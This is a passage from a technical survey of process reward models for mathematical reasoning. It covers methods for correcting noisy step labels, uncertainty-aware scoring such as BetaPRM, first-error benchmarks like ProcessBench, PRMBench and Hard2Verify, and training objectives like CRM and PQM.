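Other methods try to fix the count itself. Ding and colleagues divide the soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, starting from nothing, and cap the result at 1:

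adjusted label = min( (K/N) / c, 1 )

Here c is the share of complete solutions to the problem that get the right answer. If the completer solves a competition problem one time in eight, the correct step with a soft label of 0.125 gets an adjusted label of 1. The method uses adjusted labels near the first step with no successes, where its position is least certain, and hard labels elsewhere. It also avoids problems that the completer rarely solves. Together these changes raised the ProcessBench F1 from 19.9 to 59.1, using labels from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Dividing by c does not fix the labels of errors that the completer repairs. If the completer solves x² = 5x three times in four from the start, the false step x = 6 also gets an adjusted label of 1.

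To handle repaired errors, Xie and colleagues use a second language model to check whether a later step in each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step being judged. If it does, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. All six successes after x = 6 would then become failures, and the step would get a 0. With continuations from a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, this method raised agreement with the human labels from 61% to 68%. A continuation that uses the right value without mentioning the mistake could still count as a success.

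There is no similar check for false negatives, because a failed continuation contains no evidence that the earlier step was fine. For these, Xie and colleagues use the PRM's own opinion. They train it, let it rescore the training data, and replace a label y with the PRM's score r wherever the two differ by more than a threshold δ:

new y = r if |r − y| > δ, otherwise y

They do this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A correct step with a label of 0 and a score of 0.9 gets a new label of 0.9 in the first round.

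The PRM scored 30.4 on ProcessBench when trained on the original labels, 44.3 after the correction for repaired errors and 57.4 after relabeling, with the same 128,000 solutions each time. In one example, a solution wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime. The PRM trained on the original labels gave this step 89 out of 100, and the final PRM gave it 36. In another example, the score for a correct conversion from base 3 rose from 40 to 89.

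Relabeling assumes that when the PRM and a label strongly disagree, the label is usually wrong. Xie and colleagues justify this by saying that little noise remains after the first correction, but about three in ten labels were still wrong at that point in their own comparison with PRM800K. If the PRM has a consistent bias, relabeling can add that bias to the training data. The ProcessBench gains suggest that relabeling helped more than it hurt, at least for the models tested, which had at most 7 billion parameters.

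### Learning how far to trust a score

The methods so far give each step a single number. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that PRMs often overestimate the chance of success, and retrains them to predict several quantiles, such as a low, a middle and a high estimate. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that quantiles fitted separately can cross, so that the high estimate falls below the middle one, and gives a method for keeping them in order.

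Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, build the uncertainty into training from the start. Ordinary training on soft labels treats 12 successes out of 16 as if the success rate were exactly 0.75. Their model, BetaPRM, treats the success rate v as a hidden quantity and the count K as evidence about it. For each prefix it predicts two numbers: μ, its best estimate of v, and κ, the concentration, which is high when it expects v to be close to μ. These define a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves over the range from 0 to 1, with parameters

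α = μκ and β = (1 − μ)κ

Given v, the count K follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. Averaging over the possible values of v gives the probability of the observed count:

P(K) = C(N, K) · B(K + α, N − K + β) / B(α, β)

C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from N, and B is the Beta function. The training loss is −log P(K).

Suppose BetaPRM predicts μ = 0.5 and N is 8. If κ is very high, 4 successes have a predicted probability of about 0.27, which gives a loss of 1.3. 8 successes have a probability of 0.004, which gives a loss of 5.5. If κ is 2, every count from 0 to 8 is equally likely, so the loss is always 2.2. A confident prediction therefore has a lower loss than an uncertain one when the count is close to the predicted mean, but a much higher loss when the count is far from it.

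A second term in the loss, proportional to |μ − K/N| · κ, discourages a high concentration κ when the estimate μ is far from the ratio K/N. This term adjusts only κ during training, so it doesn't pull μ towards the noisy ratio. Removing the term lowered best-of-16 accuracy by about one percentage point in the one model tested.

The spread of the predicted distribution is

σ = √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) )

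Li and colleagues chose among 16 solutions by averaging μ over the steps and subtracting a penalty for each step with a large σ. On four sets of problems with images, this method beat a standard PRM by an average of 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points, depending on the underlying model. The standard PRM selected by average score alone, so the gain reflects the new selection rule as well as the new training.

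BetaPRM was no better at finding wrong steps. On a benchmark with human step labels, its F1 was the same as the standard PRM's for one underlying model, higher by about one point or less for two, and half a point lower for the fourth.

Its uncertainty proved more useful for deciding where to use computation. The system generates solutions in batches and stops when a pessimistic score for the best solution is higher than an optimistic score for every other solution. Otherwise, it takes another strong solution, cuts it at a low-scoring or uncertain step, and generates new continuations from there. Compared with always generating 16 solutions, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and got more answers right on all four problem sets with both models tested.

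The team also tried the same procedure with a standard PRM, using √(μ(1 − μ)) as the uncertainty. This is largest for scores near 0.5 and contains no information beyond the score. BetaPRM got more answers right in all eight comparisons and used fewer tokens in seven, so κ adds information beyond how close the score is to 0.5.

### Labeling only the first confident drop

Another response to noisy counts is to leave some steps unlabeled. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model to discard a bad step and try again before continuing. Labeling a step by the change in success rate it causes would be unreliable, because most such changes are small and each is the difference between two noisy estimates.

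In one solution by Qwen3-14B, the success rate fell from 0.89 to 0.19 over the course of the reasoning, yet no single drop between neighboring points was statistically clear. The average change was about −0.05. Detecting a change of that size reliably takes roughly 1,600 continuations at each point, by the usual formula

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² · v(1 − v) / δ²

with v = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. Across three models and five sets of competition problems, 16 continuations at each point were enough to settle only 2.3% to 24.0% of the changes between neighboring steps.

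The total drop since the start is larger and easier to detect. Xiong and colleagues estimate the success rate V₀ from the problem alone and set a barrier at 70% of it. After each step they estimate the success rate Vₜ and compute the gap

gap = 0.7 V₀ − Vₜ

They start with 8 continuations and add more, up to 16, while the gap is within one standard error of zero. If the success rate is clearly above the barrier, the step is labeled "accept". The first step that brings the success rate clearly below the barrier is labeled "reject", and labeling stops there because the success rate at later steps may be low only because of this one. Steps that remain unclear after 16 continuations get no label and are left out of training.

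This invented example uses 16 continuations at every point. From the start, the model solves the problem in 12 of 16 continuations, so V₀ is 0.75 and the barrier is 0.525. The ranges assume that the two estimates are independent.

| After step | Successes | Vₜ | Gap, plus or minus one standard error | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 16 | 0.75 | −0.36 to −0.09 | Accept |
| 2 | 9 of 16 | 0.56 | −0.18 to 0.11 | None |
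| 3 | 5 of 16 | 0.31 | 0.07 to 0.35 | Reject |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 0.38 | Not computed | None |

One standard error is a lenient threshold. About one in three steps whose true success rate lies exactly on the barrier will still get a label on a single check, and repeated checks raise that share.

The labels are used to train a small add-on to the model that decides whether to accept each new step. Part of the training compares an accepted step with a rejected one from the same prefix, so the add-on can't succeed just by recognizing hard problems. A final round of reinforcement learning rewards correct answers. The steps are long, up to 2,048 tokens, and Qwen3-14B needed only about nine per problem.

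Average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 64.6% for Qwen3-14B, from 25.1% to 30.5% for a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and from 56.7% to 66.8% for gpt-oss-20b, while the number of generated tokens rose to 1.21 to 1.40 times the original. A majority vote over eight solutions reached 62.4%, 30.2% and 70.6%, respectively, but used seven to eight times the original compute.

Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 57.1% when Xiong and colleagues labeled every step below the barrier "reject" instead of stopping at the first drop. They report no comparable test with labels on the unclear steps, so we don't know how much it helped to leave those steps out.

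### Doubt about the success rate and doubt about the step

Sampling noise causes the unclear steps in the first-drop method. A step with 9 successes out of 16 gets no label, but with 900 out of 1,600 it would get a confident "accept". With enough samples, only steps with a success rate almost exactly on the barrier would stay unresolved.

The binomial part of BetaPRM's formula already allows for luck in the count, so a low concentration κ should mean that prefixes which look similar to the model have different true success rates. The extra term in the loss makes this less clear, because it also pushes κ down for steps with middling success rates that the model has judged correctly. With 16 continuations, even a perfect estimate of 0.5 differs from the observed ratio by about 0.10 on average. In either case, the uncertainty is about the chance of reaching the answer.

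If version A left out the line "Now suppose x is not 0", markers could disagree about the division, but a capable completer would still almost always finish with 0 and 5. With 16 successes out of 16, the first-drop method would accept the step, and BetaPRM would probably learn a high μ and a high κ. A correct step on a hard problem, which no marker would dispute, may get a low κ or no label. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to compare these uncertainty estimates with steps on which several annotators disagreed, such as the borderline answers that Jacovi and colleagues set aside.

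## How step judgments are tested

Researchers test a step judge by comparing its judgments with trusted labels on solutions outside its training data. Most published scores come from three benchmarks. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, PRMBench tests whether it can detect several kinds of planted error, and Hard2Verify tests whether it can judge every step of a difficult proof. The model being tested, called the verifier, may be a PRM or a general language model instructed to check the solution.

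### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 3,400 solutions that twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote for problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Because the models put line breaks in different places, the researchers used a language model to divide each solution again so that every step was a complete piece of reasoning.

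Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the earliest error, which could be a wrong calculation, a missing condition, or a missing justification. They didn't label later steps, whose correctness is debatable once an earlier one is wrong. Even these annotators hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions.

Three annotators judged each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth, until three gave the same answer. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five annotators agreed.

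This rule still leaves many disputed solutions in the benchmark. A solution can be dropped only if the annotators give at least three different answers, because when five annotators choose between two steps, at least three must agree. Suppose that in version B of the solution to x² = 5x, three annotators mark the division as the first error and two mark the line claiming that 5 is the only solution. The benchmark keeps the solution and records the division as the first error, so a verifier that picks the last line gets no credit. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three annotators agreed on just 47.8%. Another 26.6% needed all five annotators, so two of the five disagreed with the majority.

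The score combines two accuracies. Let a be the percentage of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds the exact first error, and b the percentage of correct solutions in which it reports no error. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

| Verifier, on GSM8K | Flawed solutions (a) | Correct solutions (b) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 32.4% | 91.7% | 47.9 |
| o1-mini | 88.9% | 97.9% | 93.2 |
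| Passes everything (hypothetical) | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Math-Shepherd-7B is right on 91.7% of correct solutions but only 32.4% of flawed ones, so it fails on about two thirds of the flawed solutions. Its F1 is 2 × 32.4 × 91.7 / (32.4 + 91.7) = 47.9, while the ordinary average would be about 62. The 91.7% is weak evidence of skill, because a model that passes nearly everything does well on correct solutions without checking them. Raising that figure by 8.3 percentage points, to 100%, would increase F1 by only one point, to 48.9, while the same improvement on flawed solutions would increase it to 56.4.

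The harmonic mean is also low when a model rejects most correct solutions. Llama-3.1-8B found the first error in 44.4% of the flawed GSM8K solutions but accepted only 6.2% of the correct ones, for an F1 of 10.9.

Two verifiers with similar F1 scores can behave differently. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a training method meant to stop PRMs from accepting wrong steps. On OlympiadBench, the method raised a PRM's accuracy on flawed solutions from 54.6% to 58.5% but lowered its accuracy on correct ones from 85.5% to 72.6%, while F1 fell only from 66.7 to 64.8. The retrained PRM would suit someone who wants to catch more errors, but not someone who wants few false alarms.

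Many PRMs output a score, so the tester has to choose a threshold below which a step counts as an error, and this choice also affects the result. Zheng and colleagues used the threshold with the best F1 on GSM8K, whereas Jia and colleagues used the one with the best F1 on MATH. The same PRM can therefore get different test results in different papers.

### PRMBench

For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to include errors. The benchmark has 6,216 items with 83,456 step labels, divided into nine categories in three groups. Eight categories contain planted errors, and the ninth contains several correct solutions to the same problem, all of which the verifier should accept.

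The main score, PRMScore, is a weighted combination of two F1 scores, one for recognizing correct steps and one for recognizing wrong ones. Random guessing scores about 50. The table gives the scores of human volunteers and of GPRM-14B, the strongest model in the PRMBench comparison in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026).

| Group | Category | What the verifier must recognize | People | GPRM-14B |
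|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | Steps that add nothing | 80.2 | 69.5 |
| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | Reasoning that loops back to an earlier step | 81.7 | 64.8 |
| Soundness | Empirical soundness | A claim that contradicts established facts | 84.8 | 80.3 |
| Soundness | Step consistency | A step that contradicts another step | 85.0 | 76.1 |
| Soundness | Domain consistency | A rule that holds elsewhere but not here | 81.3 | 75.4 |
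| Soundness | Confidence invariance | A false claim stated with great confidence | 86.1 | 82.6 |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing condition or assumption | 81.6 | 65.9 |
| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | A subtly altered claim that looks right | 82.1 | 75.2 |
| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | Different correct solutions | 96.2 | 99.5 |

The model is furthest behind people on circular reasoning and missing prerequisites. Detecting either error requires checking what the earlier steps established. The human figures are rough because each comes from one volunteer's answers on 50 items.

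The labels come from the errors GPT-4o planted, not from a vote among annotators. Five volunteers checked 10% of the items and judged the planted error suitable in more than 92% of them. There is no neutral label, and a true but pointless line such as "The equation can also be written 5x = x²" counts as an error in the non-redundancy category, although a PRM800K labeller could have marked it neutral. A PRM that learned to treat neutral steps as correct may fail here because it follows a different convention. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, one of the stronger PRMs, scored 50.4 on non-redundancy, about the same as guessing.

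One published example contains several debatable labels. The solution needs the product of two sines but takes a detour through the formula for their sum. The benchmark labels eight consecutive steps as wrong, yet only two state a false value. Three others state the formula and apply it correctly, and another correctly states that the detour doesn't help. The last of the eight gives the right answer, 1/8, without deriving it. A verifier that judged each statement by its truth would disagree with most of these labels.

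Song and colleagues also found that some PRMs strongly tend to accept steps. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but caught only 21.2% of the wrong ones. For RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B, the figures were 95.0% and 13.0%.

### Hard2Verify

For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and collected 200 solutions, mostly proofs, from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The 52 annotators produced initial labels in one round, then settled disagreements in three rounds of review. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took another 63. Unlike the ProcessBench team, Pandit and colleagues resolved disputed cases and kept all 200 solutions.

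The team applies ProcessBench's harmonic mean to individual steps, whole solutions and the location of the first error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's score for locating the first error fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 here. It accepted 89.5% of correct steps and caught 22.1% of wrong ones. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 58.0 to 2.5 because it found the first error in only 1.3% of flawed solutions.

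A verifier can reject a flawed solution without correctly locating the error. Skywork-PRM-7B rejected 95.9% of the flawed solutions but found the first error in only 5.5% of them. It also accepted only 17.6% of the correct solutions, so its high rejection rate mostly reflects a tendency to reject solutions whether or not they are flawed.

Weaker verifiers often accepted claims that lacked enough support. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality for a single input, then wrote that it held for every input. The human annotators rejected the step, but the language model Seed-OSS-36B accepted it without mentioning the gap.

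The wording of the instructions also affects scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5 when asked directly for the first error, and 62.8 when asked for a verdict on every step, with the first negative verdict taken as its answer. The same change lowered Seed-OSS-36B's score from 45.2 to 33.6.

### Why best-of-N can give a different ranking

Best-of-N results depend on how a PRM ranks solutions to the same problem, while first-error accuracy depends on which steps score below a threshold. In this invented example, two PRMs score versions A and B of the solution to x² = 5x. The threshold is 0.5, and the first error in version B is the division in step 1.

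| | PRM 1 | PRM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step scores for version A (correct) | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |
| Step scores for version B (wrong) | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.45, 0.95 |
| Product for version A | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Product for version B | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Solution chosen | A | B |
| First error it reports in B | None | Step 1 |

PRM 1 chooses the right solution but never detects an error. PRM 2 judges both solutions perfectly but chooses the wrong one, because multiplying the step scores penalizes version A for having more steps. It would have chosen version A if the tester had used the lowest step score instead.

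Best-of-N also gives full credit for a right answer that follows from bad reasoning. Among the right-answer solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept, annotators found errors in 3.5% of those for GSM8K and 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH. On hard problems, a PRM that correctly gives such solutions low scores gets no credit for doing so in a best-of-N test, and its result can be worse if it then picks a solution with a wrong answer.

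Song and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on seven PRMs. PRMScores ranged from 47.0 to 65.5, while average best-of-8 accuracy ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%. Math-Shepherd-7B had the lowest PRMScore but the second-highest best-of-8 accuracy. Somers' D, which measures rank agreement from −1 to 1, was −0.05, so the two rankings were essentially unrelated. The seven models' best-of-8 accuracies were so close that chance could account for much of their order. The comparison therefore gives no reason to expect a PRM that chooses answers well to also find errors well.

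### Removing the problem or part of the solution

A verifier could do fairly well on any of these tests by recognizing steps that usually look right. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much PRMs and ORMs use the rest of the text by changing the input and measuring how much the score changed. They removed the problem, replaced it with a different one, or put random numbers in it. They also cut the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. For PRMs, they used the score of the last step as the score of the solution.

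Removing the problem changed the scores least. Putting random numbers in it generally changed them much more, especially on GSM8K. The team then ran best-of-N with the altered inputs and averaged the results over four sets of problems:

| What the PRM saw | Qwen policy, best-of-16 | Llama policy, best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66.5% | 33.0% |
| No problem statement | 66.1% | 31.1% |
| No first half of the solution | 65.5% | 30.8% |
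| No second half of the solution | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| A different problem | 65.4% | 23.2% |
| No PRM, one solution only | 64.4% | 24.8% |

The Qwen column shows results with a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, and the Llama column shows results with an 8-billion-parameter RLHFlow PRM. The Llama results are more informative because even the intact PRM added only about two points with the Qwen policy.

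Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether the text is consistent and don't really assess whether the reasoning solves the problem. The results support the part about consistency. When given the wrong problem, the Llama policy's PRM did worse than no selection, so it clearly used the problem statement when there was one. The small effect of removing the problem is harder to interpret, because a solution often repeats most of the information in the problem. A reader who saw only version A could guess the equation from the line that divides by x and gets 5.

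Cutting half a solution is also a crude way to test whether a model uses earlier steps. It can't show whether the score for "Divide both sides by x" depends on "Now suppose x is not 0". To find out, a tester would have to remove only the earlier line.

### Pairs that differ in one step

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, built pairs of correct and flawed reasoning chains from logic puzzles. They began with a chain of deductions confirmed by a symbolic prover, a program that applies logical rules exactly. They then put an error into one step and recomputed the later steps as if that step were true. The two chains are identical up to the error, and the flawed one stays coherent after it. A language model then turned both into ordinary sentences, using the same names and background.

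Three of their eleven error types concern the links between steps:

- **Missing prerequisite:** a step uses a fact that no earlier step has established.
- **Reversed rule:** the chain has the rule "if P then Q" and infers P from Q.
- **Circular dependency:** one step relies on a second, which relies on the first.

One pair is about a baker called Monkey Buns. The rules of the puzzle imply that he makes animal-shaped pastries if and only if baking brings him joy. In the correct chain, step 4 establishes that he makes these pastries, and step 5 infers that baking brings him joy. The flawed chain leaves out step 4 but draws the same conclusion. Both chains end with the same true answer, so both would pass a check of the final answer.

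The label on this example is debatable, because the missing fact about the pastries follows from facts already available at that point, and a lenient marker might call the gap an unstated step. Chi and Wang settle such cases by requiring a chain to establish each fact before using it. They apply a stricter check to errors that make a conclusion false, rejecting the example if the corrupted conclusion can still be derived from the earlier steps.

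They tested five general language models on 100 chains of seven to ten steps:

| Model | Verdicts correct, all steps | First error found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 | 94.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 57.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 63.2% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 47.9% | 16.0% |

Some gap between the columns would appear even if finding the first error were only ordinary step classification, though Chi and Wang take the gap as evidence that it is more than that. To find a first error at step 5, a model must accept four steps and reject the fifth. If Gemini-3.1's verdicts were independent and each had a 94.1% chance of being right, it would get all five right only 74% of the time. The same calculation gives 49% for GPT-5. Both models did better than these figures.

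These figures combine the error types, so they don't show how often a model noticed a missing prerequisite. The three types listed above make up only about 16% of the 20,000 training examples, and in most of the others the error is a misread logical connective such as "or". Training on the full set raised the average ProcessBench F1 of a Llama-based PRM from 4.1 to 19.2. That is still very low, but the puzzles contained no mathematical solutions, so some of the skill transferred to mathematics.

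### Current results and the steps left out

Trained PRMs still get widely different scores on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 and Math-Shepherd-7B scores 31.5, while GPRM-14B reached 75.8 in 2026. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low F1 for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels. The top score in the GPRM comparison is still o1-mini's 87.9, from a 2024 model. The comparison does not include newer leading general-purpose models, which may well score higher. On PRMBench, GPRM-14B scores 74.6 overall, about nine points below the human score of 83.8.

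On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 caught 78.7% of the wrong steps in 2025. Barkallah and colleagues later ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each solution and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This caught around 90% of the wrong steps, both with a plain prompt and with their own method of rewriting the proof. The main difference was that the rewriting method produced 28% fewer false alarms per solution.

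Errors in research mathematics are harder to find. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors later disclosed, and eight runs of either the rewriting method or a plain prompt missed roughly 40% of them. They also built a smaller test from AI-written proofs of research problems, using errors that mathematicians had found when refereeing the proofs. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 66% of these errors with the rewriting method and 54% with a plain prompt.

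That last test deliberately excludes disputed proofs. The team started with 39 proofs, removed those from one especially error-prone system, and kept only the 16 that every referee considered essentially flawless or every referee thought needed major revision. VisualProcessBench, a set of 2,866 solutions to problems with images, includes neutral labels, but *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) leaves those steps out of the overall score. ProcessBench drops solutions on which no three annotators agree, while PRMBench and Hard2Verify give every step a definite label. A verifier would get no credit on any of these tests for correctly recognizing that a step is ambiguous.

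## Training objectives that link each step to the ones before it

A standard PRM reads the whole prefix before it scores a step, but its training doesn't connect the scores to each other. As *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* points out, the usual loss adds up a separate yes-or-no term for each labeled step.

Suppose each score estimates the chance that the solution is right up to that point, and a PRM scores three consecutive steps 0.90, 0.10 and 0.90. Unless the third step corrects an earlier error, these scores contradict each other, because a solution that is probably wrong after the second step can't be probably right after the third. The loss compares each score only with its own label, so it doesn't penalize the contradiction. It also makes poor use of final answers, because a wrong answer shows that the solution went wrong somewhere, but each term in the loss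 covers only one step.

### Conditional Reward Modeling

Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM) makes every score part of one probability calculation. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution as a process that may at some step enter a wrong state, from which it can no longer reach the right answer. The number of that step is z, and the solution has T steps. If the solution never enters a wrong state, z is greater than T and the final answer is right.

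The model predicts one number for each step:

h(t) = Pr( z = t | z ≥ t )

This is the chance that the solution enters a wrong state at step t, given that it hadn't done so before. The chain rule of probability turns these numbers into two others:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

p(t) = h(t) × S(t − 1)

S(t) is the chance that the solution is still on track after step t, with S(0) = 1, and p(t) is the chance that it first goes wrong at exactly step t. Suppose the model gives four steps the error chances 0.05, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.10:

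| Step t | h(t) | S(t) | p(t) | Reward log(1 − h(t)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.050 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.903 | 0.048 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.542 | 0.361 | −0.51 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.487 | 0.054 | −0.11 |

The probability that the final answer is correct is S(4), or about 0.487. Developers already multiply an ordinary PRM's scores this way to combine them, but CRM also uses the product in training.

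The last column gives each step's reward in reinforcement learning. These rewards come from potential-based reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. They add up to log S(T), here −0.72, and step 3 accounts for about 71% of that total.

Training uses three loss terms. If the final answer is right, the loss is

L_S = −log S(T)

which is 0.72 in the example. If the answer is wrong, the loss is the sum of

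L_W = −log(1 − S(T)) and L_z = −log p(z)

With the first wrong state at step 3, these are 0.67 and 1.02.

Two of the three terms are the ordinary cross-entropy loss in different notation. L_z is −log 0.95 − log 0.95 − log 0.40, the loss for two steps labeled correct and a third labeled incorrect, with no labels after that. L_S is the loss for a solution in which every step is correct. Only L_W ties the steps together. Raising any step's error chance reduces L_W, and the strength of this upward push depends on all the other steps through S(T). The push is strong when the model gives a wrong solution a high S(T) and weak once it gives the mistake a high error chance. L_W also pushes up the error chances of the correct steps before the mistake. In the example, this cancels about 95% of L_z's downward push on the error chances of steps 1 and 2, though the effect fades as S(T) falls.

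Zhang and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd data, so z comes from continuation labels and h(t) measures the chance that the solution stops being able to reach the answer at step t. They also describe 1 − h(t) as the chance that the step is correct, which is a different quantity.

The competing reward models were retrained on the same data. The table gives results for 500 MATH problems and questions from China's 2023 college entrance exam, the Gaokao. The reward models in the best-of-128 tests use a general Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and those in the beam-search tests use a Qwen math model with 7 billion.

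| Reward model | MATH, best-of-128 | MATH, beam search | Gaokao, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | 49.2% | 60.7% | 43.7% |
| Standard PRM | 54.6% | 60.1% | 43.8% |
| PQM | 55.8% | 61.1% | 43.3% |
| CRM | 56.6% | 64.1% | 48.4% |

In best-of-128, CRM solved ten more of the 500 problems than the standard PRM, but in best-of-8 the standard PRM led by 54.2% to 53.0%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training objective, because CRM also multiplied its step probabilities while the standard PRM and PQM used the lowest step score. CRM's gains in beam search were larger, but they mostly disappeared with reward models built on Llama, where CRM reached 41.0% on MATH and PQM 41.3% at the largest search size.

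Zhang and colleagues tested how much the error positions matter by removing L_z from part of the training data. With no error positions, best-of-128 accuracy fell from 56.6% to 38.2%, lower than a majority vote. Including them for 10% of the data raised it to 47.6%. They never removed L_W, the linking term, so the experiment doesn't show how much it contributes.

### Ranking the steps of one solution

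PQM, a method by Wendi Li and Yixuan Li, links the steps of a solution by comparing them. It gives each step a Q-value, the reinforcement-learning term for the success expected after an action. The loss depends on whether correct steps have higher values than wrong ones in the same solution, so computing it requires an estimate of where the first error is.

The order of the values doesn't determine their size. If a solution's steps have the values 3, 2 and −1, adding 100 to each leaves the order and the differences unchanged. A value of 2 may therefore not mean the same thing in two different solutions. Zhang and colleagues see this as PQM's main weakness, since S(t) is a probability and means the same thing in every solution.

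The weakness has little effect when the task is to choose among solutions to one problem. PQM came within a point of CRM in best-of-128 on MATH, and it slightly outperformed CRM on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, when choosing among 8, 16 or 32 solutions. Ranking also seems to help find errors. Jia and colleagues trained PQM and a standard PRM from the same 7-billion-parameter model with the same continuation labels, and PQM had an F1 of 38.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for the standard PRM.

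### Learning error positions from final answers

CRM did badly without error positions, but Jia and colleagues train a PRM without using any. Their model predicts, for each prefix, the probability pₜ that it contains an error. They combine these predictions into one for the whole solution and compare it with the final answer. Assigning blame is difficult because the model has to identify the wrong step before it can learn from the result, and identifying wrong steps is what it is being trained to do.

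Jia and colleagues tried combining the predictions by taking the highest pₜ, which treats a solution as only as strong as its weakest step. This failed because the last prefix contains the entire solution, so the model could predict the outcome from that prefix alone. It learned to give values near zero at every earlier step and to make a real prediction only at the end, as an ORM does.

Their remedy is a weighted average that favors high predictions without ignoring the rest:

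solution prediction = Σ wₜ pₜ, where wₜ is proportional to exp(pₜ / α)

A lower temperature α puts more weight on the highest values. In the CRM example, the chance that a prefix contains an error is 1 − S(t), which is 0.05, 0.10, 0.46 and 0.51 for the four prefixes. The plain average of these values is 0.28 and their maximum is 0.51. The weighted average is 0.32 with α = 1 and 0.44 with α = 0.2.

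A high temperature α rewards the model for marking too many steps wrong. In a four-step solution whose only error is in the last step, perfect predictions would be 0, 0, 0 and 1. With α = 1 these combine to 0.48, and the model could lower its loss on this solution by marking the earlier steps wrong too. With α = 0.2 they combine to 0.98. Jia and colleagues prove that a small enough α makes the true labels the best possible predictions, under a mild assumption about how often correct prefixes appear in wrong solutions. A very small α, however, amounts to taking the maximum again.

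The new method was trained on the 445,000 Math-Shepherd solutions without their step labels, and α was set to 1 using the MATH part of ProcessBench. With the 7-billion-parameter model, its average F1 was 40.2, about two points higher than that of PQM, which had used error positions, but PQM did better on the two olympiad-level sets. With a smaller Llama model, the new method scored 37.6 and its closest competitor scored 30.9.

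Cleaner labels made a large difference. Another experiment used solutions from PRM800K, each labeled by whether human annotators had found an error anywhere in it. With a different base model and α = 0.2, F1 reached 64.3, close to the result of training on all the step labels. The team then replaced 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones still labeled "correct", and F1 fell only to 62.0. On solutions from 14 subjects, including law and health, the method scored 46.0, compared with 49.5 for full step supervision.

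### Solutions that correct themselves

Under the weakest-link assumption, a prefix that has gone wrong stays wrong. Recent reasoning models often break this rule by checking their work and changing course. Consider version D of the solution to x² = 5x. Its first four steps are those of version C, where step 3 wrongly gives x = 6 and step 4 gives the solutions as 0 and 6. Then it continues:

5. Check: 6² is 36 but 5 × 6 is 30, so step 3 was wrong and x = 5.
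6. The solutions are 0 and 5.

| Method | Step 3 | Step 4 | Steps 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels up to the first error | Incorrect | No label | No label |
| Jia and colleagues' definition | Contains an error | Contains an error | Contains an error |
| Training on the final answer (CRM, Jia and colleagues) | No error | No error | No error |
| Error propagation and cessation | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |

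The third row is a problem for both methods. Because version D ends with the right answer, CRM applies L_S and lowers the predicted chance of error for every step, including the false step 3. Jia and colleagues' training also lowers every prediction, which contradicts their own definition. They suggest, but haven't tested, handling self-correction by deleting whatever the solution has retracted and scoring only what remains.

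In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) measured how existing PRMs handle such solutions. They built two test sets in which every final answer was right. One contained solutions in which every step was correct, and the other contained solutions with mistakes that were later corrected. The table shows how often each PRM accepted the solutions as correct.

| PRM | Error-free solutions | Self-correcting solutions |
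|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
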